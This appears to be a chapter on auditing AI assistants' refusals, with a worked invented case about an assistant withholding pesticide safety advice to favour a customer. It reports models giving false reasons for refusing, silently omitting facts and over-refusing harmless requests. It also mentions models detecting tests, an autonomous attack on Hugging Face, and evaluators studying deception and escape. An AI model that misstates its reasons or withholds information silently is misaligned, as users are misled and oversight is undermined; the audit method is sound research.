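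Another jump shows how hard it is to infer a policy from such changes. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's image abroad rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. OpenAI would probably have applied a new policy on Israel to GPT-5, its newest model, though it may have been testing the policy on the older one.

Most of these studies reached the models through an API, the connection that software developers use. Ordinary users may face more restrictions. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini and ChatGPT on 100 sensitive statements through both the API and the public website. An AI judge rated 18% of each product's website answers as restricted, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of ChatGPT's. AI judges often disagreed with human judges on this question, so the size of the gap is doubtful. Neither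 company discloses that the two versions have different restrictions.

### Why an assistant's explanation is weak evidence

Dai and colleagues also compared the models' stated reasons for refusing with their behaviour. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for about 70% of its refusals. It called an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China impractically long, but it had repeated a longer article in more than 380 cases. It sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to copy the articles with attribution.

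An assistant explains a refusal the way it writes everything else, by producing text likely to fit the conversation. It has no record of which training examples taught it to decline, and it can't look up why the company chose them. But its training includes many refusals and the reasons usually given for them, such as safety, policy and length. If a separate filter stopped the request, a user who asks the model why will get a guess, often in a confident tone.

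The reasoning that some models display is not much better evidence of a cause. The Board used it for clues but warned that it doesn't reliably describe how a model reached its answer. The same caution applies to the DeepSeek audit, where the reasoning shows that the model could produce the missing information, but not why it disappeared.

A stated reason is still useful because it predicts how the assistant will respond to similar requests. If Claude really declined to criticise any political figure, it would also decline to make the flyer about Trump. If GPT-4.1 really had trouble with long articles, it would fail on other articles of the same length. When the prediction fails, the stated reason can't be the whole explanation. The reason may be wrong even when the prediction holds, because a different rule could produce the same answers.

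The Soviet editor who presented a censor's order as his own taste was using a pretext, because he knew the reason was false. A false reason from an AI assistant isn't necessarily a pretext, since possibly nobody at Anthropic knew that Claude was citing a rule about world leaders that it didn't follow. The user is misled whether or not the company knows, and Anthropic can't claim it doesn't know now that the Board has published the example.

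### What developers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows Claude to refuse without giving reasons, but says it "should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping" (quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). Claude may not deliberately give a poor answer while implying that it is doing its best. The constitution also says Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, even if a business that has built a product on Claude would prefer otherwise.

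The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to follow instructions except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", meaning an answer that helps only as far as is safe. It also says a model should be open about not fully helping, though it doesn't always have to explain why. Safe completions can be more useful than flat refusals, but Dai and colleagues worry that a smooth summary can hide that something is missing. OpenAI revises the document often, so an auditor should save the version in force on the day of the test.

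Both companies therefore promise that users will know when an assistant holds something back, but they don't promise to say which rule applied, and neither document gives users a way to appeal. The Board tested a Claude model released before Anthropic published the new constitution, so its results don't show whether the promise is kept. An auditor can test this by asking questions with known answers and counting how many of the partial replies include a statement that something was left out.

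The documents also don't cover everything.

- Anthropic says that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution.
- A company could keep a second, secret set of rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes the objection that publishing the full rules means little without a commitment to keep doing so, and that a company's internal models might follow different ones.
- Products also run on system prompts, which are instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Lawfare reports that Anthropic publishes these and that other labs don't, although xAI began publishing some of Grok's in 2025.
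- Separate filters can stop an answer however honest the model is. When Anthropic's biology filter passes a question to a weaker model, an auditor should check whether the user finds out.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates the spec from the company's framework for severe risks, which covers safeguards on its most capable models. If a filter blocks someone's biology question, they may therefore need to look outside the spec for the rule.

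### Notice and appeal under European law

The European Union already requires more than this from social media platforms. Under Article 17 of its Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a user's post, makes it less visible or suspends the account must send a clear and specific statement of reasons. It has to include

- what the platform did, where the restriction applies and, where relevant, for how long,
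- the facts behind the decision,
- whether software detected the content or made the decision,
- which law or which of the platform's own terms the content broke, and why,
- how to contest the decision.

The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. After that, the user can turn to an independent dispute body or go to court. Very small companies are exempt from the complaints procedure.

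A statement like this would have told El Touny most of what she had to press Copilot for. But Article 17 covers restrictions on material that users supply, so it doesn't clearly apply when an assistant declines to write something. The table shows how far assistants are from meeting the Article 17 standard.

| | Do people know that something is missing? | Do they learn the rule? | Can they contest it? |
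|---|---|---|---|
| **Catholic Index** | Yes, from a public list | The general rules, but seldom the reason for banning a particular book | Readers could seek a licence; authors rarely got a hearing |
| **Glavlit** | Usually not | No | Not openly |
| **Platform under the EU act** | Yes | Yes, with an explanation | Yes |
| **AI assistant** | Usually after a refusal, often not after a vague answer | Seldom, and the stated rule may be false | Usually only by rating the answer or rephrasing the question |

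The European system also has weaknesses. Platforms have filed billions of statements of reasons in a public database. Most cite the platform's own terms, often in stock phrases that give the user little information. An AI company could comply in the same way by attaching "policy violation" to every refusal.

The Board wants AI companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or pressure from a government has shaped an answer, and to name the country concerned. Since 2024, Meta has similarly told users when it removes their posts at a government's request.

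An AI company doesn't need to have a person review every refusal, which would hardly be possible. A filter makes the same mistake for thousands of people, so one successful complaint could correct it for all of them. A useful notice might tell a biologist that a virology filter blocked her question, that the company isn't accusing her of anything, and where she can ask for a review. The notice should come from the system that blocked the question, because an explanation from the model would only be a guess.

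Governments may also try to regulate hidden distortion. In July, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement aimed at companies that train models to "surreptitiously" slip ideological distortions into factual answers (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). Calvert considers that danger speculative but the refusals that the Board measured a real problem. A regulator with this power would have to decide which answers are distorted, so an auditor should also ask what the regulator gains.

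### Does disclosure help the people a rule is meant to stop?

Companies have a serious objection to full disclosure. If they publish the exact words and thresholds that trigger a filter against weapons questions, attackers can phrase their questions to avoid it. Even Glavlit had a valid reason for some secrecy, since a public list of every secret factory would have helped foreign bombers find targets.

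The objection is much weaker against telling people that a rule exists. An attacker who asks how to make a pathogen and gets no answer already knows that something stopped the request, and learns very little more from being told it was the virology filter. A biologist with an innocent question gains a lot, because she can stop rephrasing it and ask for a review. Glavlit could likewise have published its forbidden categories, listing "military factories" without any addresses. It would then have had to defend the category "plane crashes" in public.

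Sometimes a refusal reveals sensitive information, as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* did. If an assistant answers nine questions about a process and refuses the tenth, an attacker learns which step matters most. A company can avoid this by refusing the whole group of questions, but then it blocks more harmless ones. It could also make the tenth answer deliberately vague without telling the user. That might be defensible for a few steps that could lead to mass deaths, if independent experts had approved the list of steps and checked how often the method misled honest users. It would still break the promises Anthropic and OpenAI have made about openness, so the companies would have to publish the exception.

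Outside reviewers could check the details that a company can't safely publish. They would need to see the triggers, the error rates and a sample of blocked requests, and to be free to report any rule that goes beyond its stated purpose.

None of this justifies giving a false reason. A company that needs to keep a trigger secret can have its assistant say that it won't explain the refusal, which reveals no more than an invented rule about length or world leaders would. The objection hardly applies to political refusals, because learning that an assistant will mock the King of England but not the King of Thailand doesn't make anyone more dangerous.

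## Running an audit of an AI assistant and reaching a verdict

An auditor needs different kinds of evidence for the six questions. Whose safety counts is partly a moral question, and research can show whether the harm is real. Test prompts show what a rule blocks, whom it affects and what users learn about it. Usually only contracts and internal records show what the company gained and whether that influenced anyone. An audit therefore starts with desk research, moves on to testing and may end with a request for documents.

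An invented case shows how the steps fit together. A farm worker asks an assistant called Wren whether he needs gloves to spray a weedkiller made by a company called Fenmore. Wren replies that for safety reasons it can't discuss the product's toxicity. Wren's developer sells Fenmore a business service for $40 million a year.

The auditor can deal with the first two questions before testing anything. A rule against discussing toxicity could help prevent murder and suicide by poison. That aim is just, and the danger is real for questions about lethal doses. But advice on gloves and first aid prevents poisoning, and research on cancer would hurt Fenmore only through lost sales. The farm worker loses knowledge that protects him, and nobody asked whether he agreed to that. The auditor still has to test whether the danger of poisoning explains what Wren refuses to answer.

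### Writing down the predictions

Before sending any prompts, the auditor copies the stated rule word for word, dates it, and writes down what each rival explanation predicts. Otherwise, almost any pattern of refusals will seem to fit some explanation afterwards. Giving a copy to an outsider proves that nobody changed the predictions later.

| Explanation | Harmless questions about toxicity | A further test |
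|---|---|---|
| The rule works as stated | Wren answers them for every brand | It refuses questions about lethal doses for every brand |
| A crude filter | Wren refuses many for every brand | It also refuses harmless questions about bleach |
| Fear of lawsuits | Wren refuses many for any brand whose maker is in court over it | A brand in litigation whose maker has no contract with the developer |
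| A favour to a customer | Wren refuses many for Fenmore only | It also avoids Fenmore's labour disputes |
| An accident of training | Wren may refuse many for Fenmore only | The gap appears in both the app and the developer interface |

### Matched prompts and controls

The auditor writes each question once and changes only the brand. One version names Fenmore's weedkiller, another names a rival product with the same active ingredient at the same strength, and a third names a similar product whose maker is in litigation. Because the first two products are equally toxic, the hazard can't explain a difference between the assistant's answers about them. In later rounds, the auditor keeps the brand fixed and changes the user, for example from a farm worker to a doctor.

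The test also needs positive controls, which are questions that a real safety rule should block, such as how to poison someone without being noticed. Harmless questions, such as how to clean a sprayer, serve as negative controls because no safety rule should block them. Lipphardt and colleagues, who compared chatbots' websites with their developer interfaces, admit that they included no harmless statements, so readers can't tell whether the websites were stricter about sensitive subjects or about everything.

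An audit needs both harmless and harmful control questions, because a model's behavior on one kind doesn't reliably predict its behavior on the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 freely downloadable models on general safety questions and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it produced harmful material. One small model, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless requests on one benchmark but gave unsafe answers to 12% of the toxic ones. In biology, stricter models tended to refuse more questions of both kinds, so an auditor shouldn't assume either pattern.

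Al Hasan and Biswas also correct for differences in the mix of questions about each brand, which matching prevents. Suppose an assistant refuses 90% of dangerous questions and 10% of harmless ones, whatever the brand. If half the questions about Fenmore are dangerous but only a tenth of those about its rival are, the assistant will refuse 50% of the Fenmore questions and 18% of the others. The 32-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions. An auditor with unmatched questions, such as a log of real users' requests, can calculate the refusal rates for dangerous and harmless questions separately and then apply the same mix to both brands.

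### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts depends on the size of the gap that the auditor wants to detect. A standard approximation for comparing two refusal rates is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

where n is the number of different prompts in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates the auditor expects. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal. The figure 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

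Two gaps described earlier are useful examples: the Oversight Board's 14% versus 34% for political requests, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues' 3.6% versus 10.9% for users with different biographies.

| Rates compared | p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) | (p₁ − p₂)² | n per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% and 34% | 0.345 | 0.0400 | 68, or about 70 |
| 3.6% and 10.9% | 0.132 | 0.00533 | 194, or about 200 |

The second gap is little more than a third as wide as the first, which on its own would require about seven and a half times as many prompts. But rates near zero vary less from one sample to the next, so the test needs only about three times as many. The formula assumes two unrelated groups. Matched pairs usually need fewer prompts because the auditor compares each question with its counterpart, so using the formula for pairs will usually give more than enough prompts.

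Sending 20 prompts ten times each does not produce 200 independent observations. If an assistant always refuses a certain question, the tenth refusal adds nothing to what the first one showed, and the auditor has still learned about only 20 questions. Statisticians estimate the effective number of observations as

**total answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]**

where m is the number of repeats and r measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (identical). With r at 0.8, the 200 answers are worth about 24 independent ones. Twenty rewordings of one question have much the same problem. Repeats are still useful, because an assistant may refuse a question on one try and answer it on the next. The auditor should combine the repeats into one result per prompt before comparing the groups.

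To audit Wren, the auditor writes 200 harmless questions about health and safety, enough to detect even a fairly small gap. The auditor gives Wren each version of a question three times and counts a question as refused if Wren refuses at least twice.

### Sending the prompts and scoring the answers

The auditor tests the app and the developer interface separately, because the app may add its own instructions and filters. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that testing only an AI agent's model may miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testing an app can be slow. Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter every prompt by hand because they couldn't automate the chatbots' websites. Each test should start in a new chat with the memory feature off, and the auditor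 should save the date, the model's name, the type of account and the country.

The scorer then sorts the replies into full answers, partial answers with a notice that something was left out, partial answers without one, refusals by the model, and blocks by a filter. To catch silent omissions, the auditor needs to write an answer key before the test. For a question about spills on the skin, the key might list taking off wet clothes, washing for a set time, and the symptoms that call for a doctor. If the reply about the rival brand includes all of these and the reply about Fenmore leaves one out without notice, the scorer records a silent omission.

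AI models can do much of the scoring, but someone has to check their scores. Lipphardt and colleagues had three sets of judges compare the same 100 pairs of ChatGPT answers.

| Judge | Website answer more restricted | Developer interface answer more restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Two human researchers | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 5 |

Claude and the humans scored 0.04 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the judges leaned the same way, but an auditor relying on Claude alone would have reported a huge gap where people saw hardly any. Al Hasan and Biswas's two AI judges gave similar results for refusals of harmless questions but quite different ones for harmful answers. AI judges are therefore probably adequate for counting flat refusals, but much less reliable for judging how much an answer holds back.

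A judge's mistakes shrink the measured gap between two brands even when they are equally common for both. If a judge mislabels 10% of refusals as answers and 10% of answers as refusals, true refusal rates of 14% and 34% will look like 21% and 37%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, and the auditor needs about 125 prompts per group instead of 70. If the judge makes more mistakes about one brand than the other, it can create a false gap. At least two people should therefore score a random sample of the answers with the brand names hidden.

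### What the tests of Wren found

These are the invented results for the app.

| Questions | Number | Refused, Fenmore | Refused, rival | Refused, brand in litigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal doses and secret poisoning | 50 | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Harmless health and safety | 200 | 41% | 6% | 7% |
| Labour disputes and prices | 100 | 19% | 2% | 3% |

Wren evidently has a real safety rule about lethal doses and applies it to every brand. A crude filter would also have blocked the harmless questions about the rival, and fear of lawsuits would have led Wren to refuse those about the brand in litigation. Toxicity can't explain why Wren avoids questions about Fenmore's labour disputes.

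In 74 of the 200 pairs, Wren refused the harmless question about Fenmore but answered the same question about its rival. The reverse happened in only 4 pairs. If the brand made no difference, those 78 pairs should have split roughly in half. In 30 of its 118 answers about Fenmore, Wren also left out a key fact that it included when asked about the rival, and did not disclose the omission.

Through the developer interface, Wren refused only 8% of the harmless questions about Fenmore, so the cause is probably the app's filter or instructions, not the model's training. If the filter's training examples included many news stories about poisonings with Fenmore's product, it might have learned to treat the name itself as a warning sign. The tests can't show whether the app's refusals came from an accident like this or from a favour to a customer.

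### What only the company can show

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, was writing about dangerous models, but wrongful refusals raise the same problem. To learn why Wren refuses, the auditor should ask for

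- the filter's change log, with the date, author and reason for each entry,
- the filter's thresholds, meaning how sure it must be before it blocks a request, and the error rates that staff expected when they chose them,
- the app's hidden instructions to the model,
- a random sample of blocked requests, with users' personal details removed,
- any milder rule that staff considered, and why they rejected it,
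- messages about the rule between the safety, legal and sales teams.

Companies have shared some material of this kind. For a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key staff. Existing documents are usually the best evidence of motive, because they weren't written for an auditor.

Access to the model's inner workings can help too. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) trained small open models to pursue hidden aims, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. It compared each model's internal activity with that of four others and searched the part that the comparison couldn't account for. The planted aim was the top-ranked feature in all six runs. Suppressing it stopped the behaviour without affecting responses to the control prompts.

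An auditor might use this method to find a planted instruction to protect a sponsor. So far it has worked on models far smaller than the leading assistants, and it requires access to the model's internal activity, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't give the public. It also wouldn't find a rule in a filter separate from the model, or show who planted an aim or why.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

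Both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR would get company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that material and report their conclusions.

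Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Evidence of a commercial motive, or of a fear of lawsuits, would most likely be in customer data and legal advice, which fall within these categories.

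The first major report under these terms shows how much a company can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That could be a safety concern, but any company would also want to keep such material from competitors. METR could at least tell readers how much was missing and list much of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

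OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the assignments of several and argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce also states, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

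| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers' control | It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce, six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
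| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well OpenAI monitors its models | The first phase covers a single training run |
| Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings | Monitoring and debugging of training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

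If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

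None of these assignments mentions wrongful withholding. They mostly concern models that deceive people or escape control, a natural priority after the summer's incidents. Transluce might come across a model that gives false reasons for refusing, but nobody has asked Transluce to count the harmless questions that models don't answer. Companies could add this task at fairly low cost, since the evaluators already work inside them. SecureBio, one of Anthropic's evaluators, already measures wrongful refusals from outside with BioTIER. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, and the proposal could include wrongful refusals.

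An embedded evaluator at a company like Wren's might read the record that explained the Fenmore refusals but be unable to publish it because it names a customer. The public would then have to rely on the evaluator's statement that a redaction had affected the conclusion.

### Five verdicts

An auditor who has gathered the evidence can reach one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Remedy |
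|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | A just aim, a real hazard, a rule that closely matches it, and no milder rule that would work | Keep the rule, publish it and set a date for the next test |
| **Justified but too broad** | A real hazard, but many harmless refusals that don't follow the company's interests | Narrow the rule, publish its error rate and let users appeal |
| **Honest error** | The harm is absent or much smaller than claimed, or the refusals are accidental, and nothing suggests that staff knew | Lift or repair the rule and tell the people it affected |
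| **Mixed motive** | A real safety aim, and signs that another interest also shaped the rule | Keep what safety alone would justify, disclose the interest, and let people without a stake in it review the rule |
| **Pretext** | The stated reason did not move the people who made the rule, and they knew it | Correct the false reason publicly, and lift the rule unless an independent review finds a hazard that justifies it |

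Outside tests can often support the first two verdicts. The other three depend on what people knew and intended, so they usually need records or witnesses. An error is no longer honest if the company learns of it and leaves it in place.

None of the five fits a sincerely held rule that protects an unjust interest, such as the bans on teaching enslaved people to read. An auditor should reject such a rule at the first question.

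Wren's developer agrees to open its change log, which has two relevant entries. On 3 March, after a reported poisoning, the safety team blocked questions about lethal doses for all weedkillers and attached its test results. On 19 March, an account manager asked for a block on other questions that named Fenmore. The manager attached a complaint from Fenmore about Wren's answers on cancer and mentioned that the contract was due for renewal. A safety reviewer wrote that she saw no hazard. A director approved the request anyway and chose to show users the existing safety message.

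The rule of 3 March is justified and should stay. The rule of 19 March is a pretext, because the director knew that nobody had found a danger and told users otherwise. If the reviewer had found a danger in the questions about Fenmore, and the account manager had persuaded her to block more of them than the danger required, the verdict would have been mixed motive. Without the log, the auditor could have reported that Fenmore's name triggered refusals that neither the hazard nor litigation explained, but could not have accused anyone of lying.

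Wren's developer should restore the harmless answers at once and correct what it told users. It should contact the people it refused, since some may have sprayed without gloves. It also needs to stop sales staff from requesting safety blocks and look for other blocks they requested. The auditor should return in a few months with new questions.

### How audits fail

An auditor who tests enough subjects will find an apparent bias by chance. If an assistant treats the two companies in each of 20 pairs equally, and the auditor tests each pair at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one pair will show a statistically significant gap. Publishing only that pair would be misleading even if its numbers were correct. The auditor should report all 20 results and retest any surprising gap with new prompts before believing it.

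Updates to the assistant can also produce false gaps. An auditor who asks about Fenmore on Monday and its rival on Friday may be comparing two versions of the filter. Sending both versions of each question within minutes of each other, in random order, largely avoids this. The verdict still applies only to the assistant as it was on those days, so the auditor should send a small set of questions every week to check whether the audit needs repeating.

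A developer that knows the audit questions can fix the answers to those and leave similar questions unfixed. The auditor can publish half the questions, keep the other half secret and test both again later. If refusals fall from 41% to 5% on the published half but only to 38% on the secret half, the developer has mainly changed how the assistant answers the published questions. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, a problem Apollo Research raises about outside evaluations. Real users' questions, with the spelling mistakes left in, are harder to recognise as a test than a neat list.

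Auditors have their own interests. An outsider gets more attention for finding a pretext than for finding a sensible rule, while an embedded evaluator may worry about not being invited back. METR is funded by donations and discloses unavoidable conflicts, but it depends on the companies for access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides how much more they may see. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

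Disclosing such ties helps, but readers can't tell how much a tie has changed a result. It is better to have people with opposing interests criticize the audit's design while it can still change. In the Wren case, the auditor could show the weedkiller questions to a farm workers' union and to an industry toxicologist, and ask each to mark the ones Wren should refuse. Wren's developer should see the draft report in time to correct factual errors, but should have no say in the verdict.
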